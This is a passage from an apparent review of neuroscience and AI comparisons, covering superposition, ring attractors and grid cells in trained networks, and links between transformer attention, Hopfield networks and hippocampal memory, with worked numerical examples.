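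Nonlinear mixed selectivity is useful because it makes a linear readout sufficient, whereas reading out features in superposition usually requires a nonlinear step, such as a rectifier. According to Shi and colleagues, if a linear readout must recover every combination of active features, the number of units needed grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once. With more elaborate methods that exploit sparsity, it grows roughly in proportion to that number.

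Mixing can also make the original variables harder to recover. Shi and colleagues describe calculations by Orhan and Ma (2015) in which neurons added their responses to two stimuli. This made the separate stimuli harder to recover than halving the strength of every neuron's response did. That loss may be acceptable in a brain area that computes something from both stimuli rather than representing each one.

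A typical monkey experiment cannot settle whether brains use superposition. Superposition depends on most features being absent most of the time, but every picture in the example has a shape and a colour. The experimenters also choose the variables, which affects how a neuron is classified. A neuron that fires only for a blue star has mixed selectivity if the variables are shape and colour, but pure selectivity if "blue star" counts as a feature. A better test would need recordings from many neurons during varied natural experience, and a way to find the features without listing them beforehand.

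### Sparse autoencoders and brain recordings

Researchers have begun to try sparse autoencoders for this. *BrainExplore* (2025) trained one on functional MRI scans of people looking at pictures, which measure changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. There were only about 10,000 measured responses, so the researchers added about 120,000 that a network had predicted from images. The measured responses were much noisier than the predicted ones, and simply mixing the two made the features too sparse for one and not sparse enough for the other. Since there were twelve predicted responses for every measured one, some of the features may come from the network rather than the brain. Since a voxel averages over so many neurons, its features cannot show whether individual neurons store several things in superposition.

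*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) places a sparse autoencoder inside POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings of individual neurons in the visual cortex of 256 mice. The autoencoder's features describe the transformer's activations, so they can help researchers understand what the transformer has learned about the mice. As with a digital twin, researchers would still have to test the features against the neurons themselves.

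### Whether single neurons and units are special

A population's activity patterns can be rotated so that each new axis is a blend of all the original units, without changing the distances between patterns or what a linear readout can compute. If only the population as a whole carried meaning, a single unit would be no more informative than a random blend of units. Researchers call the units a privileged basis if they are special in some way.

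In an artificial network, an activation function such as a rectifier acts on each unit separately, so rotating the activations first would change the result. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that this encourages features to line up with units, though they often don't. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concludes that the choice of axes matters in a network, but that different sets of axes can give the same accuracy.

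de Varda and colleagues tested the question in 12 language models. They gave two models the same 627 sentences, matched each unit in one to the single best-correlated unit in the other, and checked the match on sentences they had held back. Then they rotated one model's activations at random and repeated the matching. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original units and 0.25 after rotation. The drop is small, but it occurred in all 12 pairs they compared.

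They also matched the models' units to voxels in the language areas of people who had read the same sentences. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, and again every model did worse. These matches are very weak, since a correlation of 0.065 accounts for less than half a per cent of a voxel's variation. A rotation chosen to maximise the match did better than the original units, so the researchers call the axes "partially canonical". They cite Khosla and colleagues (2026), who found a similar advantage for the original axes in networks for vision and hearing and in the sensory cortex.

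*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that the demands of a task can push different systems towards the same axes. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove a result of this kind for an idealised network that learns to classify inputs. If the network has exactly as many units as there are underlying variables, its activations cannot be negative, and it uses as little activity as possible, then each unit ends up representing one variable. Intuitively, a unit representing "star minus circle" would have to go below zero for a circle. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so it would need a constant background rate to subtract from, which uses energy. Two separate neurons, one for stars and one for circles, can both stay silent when neither shape is present. The proof also assumes that the variables are never negative, and when Zhou and Klindt dropped this assumption, the units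 matched the variables much less closely.

The theory implies that units with a clear meaning are the most likely to have a counterpart in another system. Zhou and Klindt found this in all 12 comparisons between four image-recognition networks, and more weakly in language models. They then compared neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, of two macaques that had seen the same 3,200 pictures. The correlations had the predicted sign in both directions of comparison (0.158 and 0.135), but neither was statistically significant, and the recordings covered only 110 neurons in one monkey and 58 in the other.

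## Keeping track of heading and position: ring attractors and grid cells

An animal walking in the dark can keep track of its position by adding up its own turns and steps, a calculation neuroscientists call path integration. Some neurons track the animal's heading, and others track its position. Researchers have trained recurrent networks to track both. The networks that track heading resemble the brain even in their wiring. Units in the networks that track position sometimes resemble neurons too, but researchers still disagree about why.

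### How a ring attractor stores a heading

An attractor is a pattern of activity that a recurrent network returns to after a small disturbance. To store a heading, a network needs one such pattern for every direction and a way to move smoothly between neighboring patterns. A network with these properties is called a ring attractor. It behaves like a marble in a circular groove, which rolls back if nudged up the side but moves easily along the groove.

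A simple model has eight "compass" cells, numbered clockwise, that stand for headings 45 degrees apart. Each is either on or off. A cell that is on sends +1 to itself and its two neighbours, and −1 to the other five. At the next time step, a cell is on if its total input is above zero.

Suppose cells 3, 4 and 5 are on. Cell 4 receives +1 from all three, for a total of 3. Cells 3 and 5 each receive 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Cells 2 and 6 each receive −1, and the remaining three each receive −3. The same three cells therefore stay on, and this "bump" of activity is the network's memory that the animal faces direction 4. The connections are the same all the way round, so the bump can rest at any of the eight positions.

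Suppose noise also switches on cell 8. Its inhibition lowers the totals of cells 3 and 5 to zero, so they switch off. The bump switches cell 8 off too, which leaves only cell 4. At the next step, cell 4 switches its neighbours back on, which restores the bump.

The network needs two more sets of cells, called shifters, to move the bump. Each compass cell drives one clockwise and one anticlockwise shifter. A clockwise shifter sends +2 to the compass cell one step further clockwise and −2 to the cell one step back. An anticlockwise shifter does the reverse. While the animal keeps still, both sets are equally active and cancel each other out. When it turns clockwise, only the clockwise shifters are active. Cell 3's total then falls from 1 to −1 and cell 6's rises from −1 to 1, so the bump moves to cells 4, 5 and 6. The bump stays there when the turn ends.

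If the bump of activity slips along the ring, nothing pulls it back to the right place, so small errors in heading add up until the animal sees a landmark.

### The fly's compass

Theorists proposed circuits like this for mammals in the 1990s, but the best evidence comes from the fruit fly. Its compass neurons (E-PG neurons) have their dendrites in the doughnut-shaped ellipsoid body. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes a single bump of calcium activity that moves around the doughnut as the fly turns and continues to follow the fly's heading in darkness.

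Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) had recorded this activity in flies that could see landmarks. Kakaria and de Bivort (2017), in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, point out that it had several properties of a ring attractor. The bump persisted when the landmark disappeared. When the fly saw two competing landmarks, the activity locked onto one and only rarely switched to the other, as expected if broad inhibition lets only one bump survive. Kim and colleagues (2017) combined calcium imaging with optogenetics and inferred from the activity's response that compass neurons with similar headings excite one another and those with very different headings inhibit one another. These were effective connections, meaning that other cells could lie between the neurons.

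Researchers mapping the wiring have identified cells for each part of the mechanism. *A unified mechanism for innate and learned visual landmark guidance* models a circuit with three excitatory cell types (E-PG, P-EG and P-EN) and one inhibitory type (Delta7). The P-EN neurons are the shifters. They receive input from the compass neurons in a second structure, the protocerebral bridge, and connect back to neighbouring compass neurons. Those on one side of the bridge respond to clockwise turns, and those on the other side to anticlockwise turns.

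*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* reports that the connections between these cell types follow the same pattern all the way round the ellipsoid body, as a ring attractor requires. The bridge is shaped like a handlebar and has two ends, which could leave a gap in the ring. Two other types of neuron connect only near the ends and may close the gap.

Mammals have neurons with similar responses, but according to *Estimating orientation in natural scenes*, they are spread over several brain regions. The evidence for matching wiring therefore comes mainly from the fly.

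### A network trained to track heading

Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, tested whether training alone would produce such a circuit. They trained a recurrent network of 100 units, with random initial connections, to output the sine and cosine of the current heading. The network received the starting direction and then, every 25 milliseconds, the turning speed, which the researchers roughly matched to that of rats and flies. The training also penalised high activity.

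The trained network contained compass units, which responded to heading but hardly to turning, and two groups of shifters, which responded to heading together with turns in one direction. In each group, the preferred headings covered the full circle. The weights also had the expected pattern. Compass units excited others with similar headings and inhibited those with opposite ones. Clockwise shifters excited compass units slightly clockwise of their own heading and inhibited those on the other side, and anticlockwise shifters did the opposite.

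The researchers then cut connections while the simulated animal was still. When they cut the output of the compass units, the bump dissolved, and when they restored it, the bump formed again without any outside signal. When they cut the output of the clockwise shifters, the bump drifted anticlockwise, because nothing cancelled the output of the anticlockwise shifters. When they disconnected both groups of shifters, the bump stayed where it was. Compass units therefore hold the heading and shifters update it, as in the eight-cell example.

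The network's wiring matches the fly's in how types of cell connect, but not in individual connections. In the fly, shifters connect to compass neurons one-to-one, while each shifter in the network excites several compass units. The network's compass units inhibit one another directly, whereas the fly uses separate Delta7 cells. The trailing inhibition from the shifters had not been observed in flies when Cueva and colleagues wrote. Even so, the match in wiring is stronger evidence than a match in responses, because the training target specified only the heading, not how the units should connect.

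### Grid cells

Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire when an animal is in one or a few particular places. Grid cells, in the neighbouring medial entorhinal cortex, fire at many places, which form a regular lattice of triangles across the floor. Each firing place has six nearest neighbours, arranged in a hexagon. *Hexagons all the way down* uses a standard idealisation, in which a grid cell's activity is the sum of three waves:

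r(x) = cos(k₁·(x − x₀)) + cos(k₂·(x − x₀)) + cos(k₃·(x − x₀))

Here x is the animal's position. The vectors k₁, k₂ and k₃ have the same length and point in directions 60 degrees apart. They set the spacing and tilt of the lattice, and x₀ shifts it. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Cells in a module have the same spacing and tilt and differ only in x₀. A rodent has a handful of modules.

Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain why this suits path integration in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* If one cell in a module is active and the animal takes a step north, the next active cell must be the one whose lattice lies a step further north. This is true everywhere the first cell fires, so the module needs only one rule for a northward step.

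Several modules together can distinguish those firing places, even though a single module cannot. Suppose an animal moves along a line, and one module has three cells that fire in turn, one per step, while a second module has four. The same pair of cells is active only once every 12 steps, so these seven cells can distinguish 12 positions. Adding a third module of five cells raises this to 60 positions with 12 cells, whereas a code with one place cell per position would need 60 cells.

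A module works like a ring attractor with an extra dimension. When the animal walks one lattice spacing in either of two lattice directions, the module's activity returns to the same pattern. The patterns therefore form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that closes on itself in two directions. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, found this shape in brain recordings. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports it even in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads held still. Those mice moved in only one dimension, so the second dimension probably came from the circuit.

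Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) conclude in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* that rhythmic activity plays a key part in producing the torus. In the simulations of *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, attractors with different geometries produced grid maps with similar spacing and regularity, so a hexagonal map is not enough to identify the wiring behind it.

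Dorrell and Whittington cite some more direct evidence about the wiring from Vollan and colleagues, who used spike timing to estimate which cells connect. Some cells in the entorhinal cortex fire in a grid pattern but also prefer one direction of movement, like the fly's shifters. The estimated connections ran from grid cells to these direction-sensitive cells, and from those back to grid cells whose lattice was displaced in the preferred direction, as attractor models predict.

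They also cite Gil and colleagues (2018), who removed a receptor from a region of the mouse brain that includes the entorhinal cortex. This disrupted grid cells but spared other spatial cells, and the mice got worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington call the behavioural evidence specific and strong. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, see little direct evidence, because grid cells are difficult to separate cleanly from the cells around them.

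### Networks trained to track position

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained networks to work out a simulated animal's position from its velocity, a task called path integration. Some units developed grid-like maps, and others responded near walls or in parallel bands. The same year, Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in a larger network that learned to navigate. Both results suggested that grid cells might be a natural solution to path integration.

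However, the units matched real grid cells poorly. Many of Cueva and Wei's grids were square. Sorscher and colleagues found that the units in Banino and colleagues' network scored no higher for hexagonal regularity than smoothed random noise. When the simulated animal walked out through a gap in the wall, most units stayed at the values they had at the boundary, whereas real grid cells keep tracking the animal's position.

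Sorscher and colleagues obtained regular hexagonal grids and had a theory that explained them. They trained networks to produce the activity of simulated place cells at each position. The result depended on the shape of these target place fields and on whether the hidden units could have negative activations. A broad target field gave square grids. Other target fields had an inhibitory surround, which means that the place cell's activity falls below its resting level just outside its preferred place. These fields gave irregular blobs when hidden units could have negative activations, and hexagonal grids when they could not.

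The surround matters because it changes which spatial frequencies are strongest in the target. A one-dimensional place field shaped like a Gaussian (a bell curve) of width 1 has relative power of about 1, 0.37 and 0.02 at frequencies 0, 1 and 2. Its strongest component, at frequency 0, is uniform activity, which cannot form a grid. Adding a surround by subtracting a Gaussian twice as wide and half as high changes these values to about 0, 0.22 and 0.02, with a peak at an intermediate frequency. A network that reproduces these targets efficiently will tend to use waves of that frequency, which in two dimensions can run in any direction.

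Non-negative activations then favour three waves 60 degrees apart, which make a hexagonal grid. Their sum reaches 3 at its peaks but never falls below −1.5. Two waves at right angles, which make a square grid, range from 2 to −2. The hexagonal pattern's troughs are shallower relative to its peaks, so less of it is lost when activations cannot go below zero.

### The dispute over the targets

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) challenged the claim that training on path integration produces grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the type of network, the activation function, the training algorithm and the target. Most networks learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grids, even though the researchers concentrated on settings close to those that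 had produced grids before. The test for grids was also lenient, since a network passed if even one unit scored above a threshold.

The choice of training target determined whether grid cells developed. They did not develop in networks trained to report plain coordinates or Gaussian place fields, but they did with targets called differences of softmaxes, which have an inhibitory surround. The softmax function scales the activities of all the simulated place cells so that they add up to 1, which makes wider bumps lower. Earlier papers from Sorscher's group had described their targets as differences of Gaussians of equal height, but the code used softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues used equal heights, no grids formed. The one-dimensional example shows why. With a surround as high as the centre, the power at the three frequencies is about 1, 0.11 and 0.02, so uniform activity dominates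 again.

The width chosen for the target fields also set the spacing of the grid, so the model did not predict it. The networks formed only one module. Real place cells lack the inhibitory surround, their fields vary in size, and they often have several fields each. When Schaeffer and colleagues kept the surround but gave the targets varied sizes and multiple fields, the grids disappeared, although the networks still tracked position accurately.

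Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that these results agreed with their theory, because hexagonal grids "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and fail to appear when it predicts they should not. This is a good response to the reported share of networks with grids, since that share depends on which settings the experimenters include, and many of the 11,000 networks had targets for which the theory would not predict hexagons.

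It answers the objection about path integration less well. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, argue that the theory is about the frequencies in the targets. It applies equally to networks that receive no velocity and so cannot path-integrate. Sorscher and colleagues' own experiments included such a network, and it formed hexagons under the same conditions as the others. The summary of their 2023 paper nevertheless links the grids to path integration "under simple biologically plausible constraints", although a separate blurb on the first page states that the surround is essential.

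The two groups also disagreed about how reliably grids form when the theory predicts them. The defenders reported that grids still formed when they changed the width of the target fields, but they tested only widths of 11 to 13 centimetres. The critics tested widths of 8 to 20 centimetres and found that grids often disappeared, even after they enlarged their networks to match the defenders' 4,096 units. They also ran a dense search of settings where the theory predicted grids, using difference-of-Gaussians targets. Only one of 1,086 runs did as well as runs with softmax targets, and two runs with that run's settings but different random seeds did not.

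The defenders also released code in which Gaussian targets without a surround produced square grids. The code used a more elaborate network and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, in this case half of them at a time. When the critics reduced the dropout, the grids disappeared, but path integration worked as well as before.

Dorrell and Whittington do not think sensitivity to settings rules out the theory, because a brain could use the right ones. They consider the surround a more serious problem, because there is no evidence that place cells have one. That emphasis seems right, because the theory explains when these networks form hexagons, but it explains the brain's grid cells only if the brain has something equivalent to the targets. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues conclude in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) that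 the brain probably has no such equivalent, and that biological grid cells have a different origin.

### Grids from other objectives

Some researchers have since replaced the place-cell targets with more general requirements. One is that equal distances in space should correspond to equal changes in the units' activity, at least over short distances. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) reports hexagonal grids in several types of recurrent network trained with a constraint of this kind. Dorrell and Whittington show that this constraint also favours one band of frequencies, because very slow waves hardly change over a short distance and very fast ones give nearby places dissimilar activity.

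Path integration does align the grids in these models. Without it, networks with a distance requirement or place-cell targets still form hexagonal grids, but the grids' orientations fall into two groups about 30 degrees apart, which real modules do not show. The alignment makes sense because the rule for a northward step works only if all the lattices are shifted copies of one another.

Whether a network develops several modules also depends on how the objective scores its code. If the objective rewards the network for pushing apart positions that are already easy to distinguish, combining modules does little to improve the score. Dorrell and colleagues (2023) used an objective that stops rewarding separation once two positions are distinct enough. With few units, the network developed several aligned grid modules if it had to path-integrate, and irregular cells that each fired in many places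 if it did not. With more units than positions, every version developed place cells. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) obtained several modules with the same kind of objective, although their network also needed a distance requirement, a limit on activity and fixed total activity.

These networks explain more features of grid cells from more plausible assumptions, but none reproduces the whole mechanism. The models with several modules use a separate set of weights for each movement, so they have no counterpart to the direction-sensitive cells. Ordinary recurrent networks could have such cells, but Dorrell and Whittington know of none that uses them to path-integrate. Schøyen, Pettersen and their colleagues found that cells with band-like maps did the path integration instead, and that the networks could still path-integrate without their grid cells.

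Chu and colleagues (2025) explain that the network splits movement into two directions, tracks each with a ring attractor, and then builds grid units from the results because the training objective rewards grid units. The grid units in these networks therefore match the responses of neurons, but not the wiring or the causal role that attractor models give to grid cells.

### How much a tuned likeness is worth

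Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that different objectives can lead to the same responses, and that one objective can have many solutions. Both points weaken the inference that brains have grids for the same reason a network does. The inference is even weaker if the researchers adjusted the network's design until grids appeared. Suppose each of 20 designs independently has a 10 per cent chance of producing grids for reasons that have nothing to do with the brain. Someone who tries them all has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that produces grids. Reporting the failed designs too would show that the success is weak evidence about the brain.

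The heading network is less open to this objection because its target was the sine and cosine of the heading, about the simplest description possible, and a second training algorithm gave similar results. Networks trained on the equivalent for position, the x and y coordinates, did not develop grid cells in the 2022 sweep. Heading may be a more constraining problem than position. Schaeffer and colleagues expect single units to match single neurons only where the demands of a task outweigh all other differences between the network and the brain.

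A model is also more convincing if its predictions come before the data. Hand-built attractor models predicted that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relationship in different environments and behavioural states, and experiments later confirmed this. Cueva and colleagues' network predicts that, in the fly, shifters inhibit the compass neurons behind the bump, and that clockwise and anticlockwise shifters connect to each other in a specific pattern. Researchers can test both predictions by combining the fly's wiring map with recordings and optogenetics.

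## Attention in transformers and memory in the hippocampus

A ring attractor holds one value, the current heading, but a brain that remembers last week's dinner has to store many separate patterns and find the right one from a partial cue, such as the name of the restaurant. In mammals, this kind of memory depends on the hippocampus. Attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer, also finds stored items by how well they match a cue, and several groups have asked whether attention and the hippocampus work alike.

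### Attention as retrieval

An attention head multiplies each token's list of numbers by three learned matrices to produce three new lists: a query q, a key k and a value v. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) compares keys to a book's index, which helps a reader find the right page, and values to the book's text, which contains the information the reader wants.

The head compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The softmax function turns these scores into weights:

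wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √D) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √D)

D is the number of entries in a key. The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If "bat" comes after "baseball", a head could give "baseball" a high weight and use its value to add sports features to "bat".

### One update of a Hopfield network

In 1982 John Hopfield described a recurrent network that stores patterns as attractors, so that a damaged version of a pattern settles back into the original. With 100 units, it can store about 14 random patterns if small errors are acceptable. Later versions store far more. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, introduced one whose units can take any value, with this update rule:

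new state = X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

Each column of X is a stored pattern, and ξ is the current state. Xᵀξ measures how well the state matches each pattern, and β sets how strongly the best match dominates.

If the network stores the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and starts from the state (1, 0), the state's matches with the two patterns are 1 and 0. At β = 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the new state is (0.73, 0.27), a blend of the two patterns. At β = 5, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, so the new state is almost exactly the first pattern.

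Further updates at β = 1 move the state towards (0.5, 0.5), the average of everything stored. At β = 5, the network repairs damage, taking (0.8, 0.4) to (0.88, 0.12) after one update and (0.98, 0.02) after two. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update is usually enough if the patterns are distinct. They also report that attention heads in a transformer's first layers mostly average over all tokens, while those in later layers average over smaller groups.

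If ξ is a query, the stored patterns are keys and β is 1/√D, the softmax in this rule gives exactly the weights of attention. A Hopfield network returns a blend of the keys, whereas attention returns a blend of the values, so Ramsauer and colleagues add a matrix that converts keys into values. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) states that a plain update matches a transformer with a single head and no learned matrices for queries, keys and values. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) states that, for modern Hopfield networks in general, the match holds only in the limiting case where some units settle instantly compared with others. A transformer also performs just one update per layer, so it never settles into an attractor as the fly's compass does.

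### A transformer that learns a map

Hopfield networks had long served as models of memory in the hippocampus, so the identity suggested a link between transformers and that part of the brain. In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) trained a modified transformer to predict what a simulated animal would see next. For example, the animal sees a cat, then goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig. If it now goes west, it should see the cat again. It has never taken that last step, so it has to know that the four moves lead back to the start. The researchers trained the network in many environments with the same layout but different objects.

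The model differed from an ordinary transformer in three ways. Queries and keys used only the animal's position, and values used only what it saw. The network could attend only to past steps. A small recurrent network computed the position code from the previous code and the latest move, whereas an ordinary transformer marks each token's place in the sequence with a fixed code. Some units in this code developed maps like those of grid cells, and others developed banded maps.

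Whittington and colleagues then compared the network with the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine (TEM), an existing model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. TEM updates its position code by the same formula. It multiplies every element of the position code by every element of the observation to form a memory p, and stores it by adding the products pᵀp to a weight matrix M. Given a query q, the network computes

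qM = Σ (q·p)p

where the sum runs over the stored memories. Each memory comes back in proportion to its match with the query, as in attention without the softmax.

When keys overlap, the softmax reduces interference from the wrong memory. For example, with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the query (1, 0), the dot products are 1 and 0.6. Without a softmax, the second memory therefore contributes heavily, even though the query matches the first key exactly. A softmax with β = 5 reduces the second memory's weight to 0.12.

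The derivation therefore shows that a simplified TEM performs attention without a softmax. It covers one retrieval step with no activation function and assumes that two sets of extra weightings are constant, which Whittington and colleagues consider likely after training. They state that their case rests on this relationship between models, not on the network having learned the same representations as the brain.

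The evidence about recorded cells is much weaker. The main text shows examples of the network's maps beside published maps of real grid cells but doesn't measure how similar they are. The grid-like units are also in the recurrent position code, which ordinary transformers lack, so they provide little evidence about attention.

In a version of the network laid out as neurons, attention contributes a separate set of "memory neurons", one for each stored memory, and the softmax keeps most of them quiet. Each therefore fires only in a small area, like a place cell, and changes its preferred place at random when the animal enters a new environment. Real place cells change less randomly, tending to move to places that fit the firing of particular grid cells. Whittington and colleagues suggest that other hippocampal neurons, driven directly by the position code, could account for this. They also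 point out that with one neuron per memory, storage grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, despite the very large capacity that theorists have calculated for some modern Hopfield networks.

### Induction heads and the order of recall

Attention heads in ordinary language models can be compared with human behaviour. If a model reads "light cat table water light cat", a good guess for the next word is "table", because "table" followed "cat" last time. An attention head called an induction head makes this guess by finding the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token and raising the probability that it comes next.

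An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. The earlier head can add to each token a record of the token before it, so "table" is marked as having come after "cat". The induction head then searches for that record. Alternatively, the earlier head can find the first "cat" and pass its position, 2, to the second "cat". The induction head then looks up position 3.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares induction heads with a model of free recall. In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then say as many as they can in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that was near it on the list, more often a later one than an earlier one. Psychologists measure this with the conditional response probability, which is the probability that the next word recalled comes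 from a given distance, or lag, before or after the previous one on the list.

The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) explains the pattern with a context that changes slowly as the words go by:

new context = ρ × old context + β × current word

Here β sets how fast the context changes, and ρ = √(1 − β²) keeps its overall size constant. The model links each word to the context just before it. With β = 0.6 and ρ = 0.8, the context linked to "table" contains "cat" at strength 0.6, and the context linked to "water" contains "cat" at 0.48. The context linked to "light" does not contain "cat", because "light" came before it. Recalling "cat" therefore brings back "table" most strongly, then "water". The model can also restore the old context in which it first met "cat". That context resembles the contexts of the words on both sides, so the model sometimes moves backwards and recalls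 "light".

CMR uses a word to retrieve its old context, then uses that context to retrieve the next word. These two steps correspond to the version of the induction mechanism that passes a position, with the context in place of the position code. But CMR has no softmax in these steps, and it updates its context one word at a time.

Ji-An and colleagues gave language models a list of 100 common words in random order, followed by the same list again. For each word in the second copy, they recorded how strongly an attention head attended to the same word in the first copy and to the words within five places of it. They averaged these scores at each lag and adjusted CMR's parameters to fit the resulting curve. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters.

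Across 12 models, the 20 strongest induction heads had an average error of 0.11 when fitted with CMR and 1.0 when fitted with the bell curve. The fitted rates of context change were in the range found for people. The gap between the two errors may exaggerate CMR's advantage. The error is relative to the variance of the scores, probably across lags, in which case a flat line would also have an error of about 1. A narrow bell curve centred on the next word should fit an induction head better than that. But an error of 0.11 is small, so CMR describes the heads well regardless of how the bell curve fits.

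The researchers also ablated the tenth of the heads that CMR fitted best. They measured how much each model gained from context by comparing how well it predicted the 500th and 50th tokens of a natural text. Most models gained less than when the researchers ablated the same number of random heads. The result shows that these heads matter, but Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show their resemblance to human recall is the reason. They add that other heads may compensate for the missing ones.

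Salvatore and Zhang (2025), in *Sequence-to-sequence models with attention mechanistically map to the architecture of human memory search*, extend the comparison by relating CMR to recurrent translation networks with attention. These networks are a more natural match than transformers because they also update their state one word at a time. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* compares how people and a small transformer learn from examples in front of them. In the transformer, one attention head tied each item to its label before a search took place. People's mouse movements suggested that they also linked items to labels before searching. Both studies compare models with other models or with behaviour, so neither shows which neurons carry out these processes.

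### Keys in the hippocampus, values in the cortex

Gershman and colleagues propose that the hippocampus stores keys and the neocortex stores the content of memories as values. This builds on hippocampal indexing theory, which predates transformers. Keys need to be easy to tell apart, while values need to be accurate. In a small simulation, training moved the keys of different classes far apart and moved the values towards the content they had to reproduce.

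Some of the best evidence for this division comes from rats that had received a shock in one box. A day later, they froze in that box but not in another, and a week later they froze in both. A brief return to the original box made the fear specific to it again, but not in rats with hippocampal damage. Gershman and colleagues conclude that the reminder activates the right key, and that without a hippocampus there is no key to activate. In other experiments, patterns of cortical activity from the original event returned during recall, and this depended on the hippocampus.

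They also argue that people can use a key without retrieving its value. For example, people can often tell that they know the answer to a trivia question before they can produce it. A match between query and key would explain this feeling, whereas many standard memory models have to retrieve some content before they can recognise anything.

The proposal also implies that people forget mainly because retrieval fails, while the memories survive. In one experiment, people learned where words appeared. Over time, they recalled fewer locations, but recalled those just as precisely. To illustrate this, Gershman and colleagues trained a small network to tell the digit 0 from 1, then to tell T-shirts from trousers. Its accuracy on digits fell from about 99 to 9 per cent. Gradient descent changes a layer's weights by adding a product of input and error at every step, so the researchers could treat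 each input as a key and each error as a value. When they amplified the terms from the digit training, the network could recognise digits again.

This shows less than it seems to, because the researchers needed a list of the separate terms. The weights contain only the total, and a total of 7 could come from 3 + 4 or 5 + 2. A brain would need some way of keeping its memories separate to recover them like this. Gershman and colleagues call the connections they draw speculative. When people learn overlapping routes, hippocampal patterns for the shared stretches become less alike than chance resemblance between the places would suggest. The theory implies that this change should be reversible, but that prediction is still untested.

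### Astrocytes and the softmax

If neurons do perform attention, they need a way to compute the softmax. Its denominator adds up the matches for all the stored tokens, and a single synapse has no access to that total. In *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023) propose that the total is supplied by astrocytes, non-neuronal cells that wrap around synapses. A single human astrocyte can cover between 270,000 and 2 million synapses. When neurons release chemicals, calcium rises in the astrocyte, which can then strengthen or weaken the synapses.

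The proposed circuit first stores the tokens and then reads them. During storage, synapses between neurons accumulate products of keys and values, while connections from neurons to the astrocyte accumulate the keys alone. During reading, a query activates the neurons. The astrocyte's calcium level becomes proportional to the sum of all matches, and the astrocyte divides the strength of every synapse by that level. In the earlier example with β = 1, the two exponentiated matches are 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total of 3.72 gives the weights 0.73 and 0.27.

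Kozachkov and colleagues show mathematically and in simulation that this circuit approximates attention. Each ingredient has some biological support. For example, experimenters have seen astrocytes in the hypothalamus scale the excitatory synapses they cover by a common factor. But Kozachkov and colleagues did not record astrocytes computing a softmax. They also derive a mechanism without astrocytes and leave it to experiments to decide between the two.

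Later models have the same limitation. *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (2023) describes a network that can store images and, in a special case, approximates attention, but tests it only in simulations. *Emergent Self-Attention from Astrocyte-Gated Associative Memory Dynamics* (2026) cites experiments in which astrocytes became active again during recall and helped to stabilise particular memories. These experiments are good evidence that astrocytes take part in memory, but astrocytes could do this without dividing by a total.

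### Where transformers and human memory differ

A standard transformer keeps an exact key and value for every token in its context and can compare a new token with all of them at once. A person hears words one at a time. In CMR with ρ = 0.8, a word's strength in the context falls to about a tenth after ten more words, and the model keeps no exact copy of earlier contexts. Even with their exact record, language models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long text, which Ji-An and colleagues think may be related to similar patterns in human recall.

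Human memories also change after the event. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) describes systems consolidation, in which new memories depend heavily on the hippocampus at first and gradually come to rely on networks in the neocortex. Hippocampal patterns can change during learning too, as with the overlapping routes. In a standard language model, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay fixed as the text continues, and nothing from the context enters the weights unless someone trains the model further.

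Gershman and colleagues give evidence that some memories that seem lost come back with the right cue, which complicates the claim that human memory is lossy. But this shows only that some forgotten memories survive, and even if all forgotten memories survived, people would still lack a transformer's direct access to each stored item.

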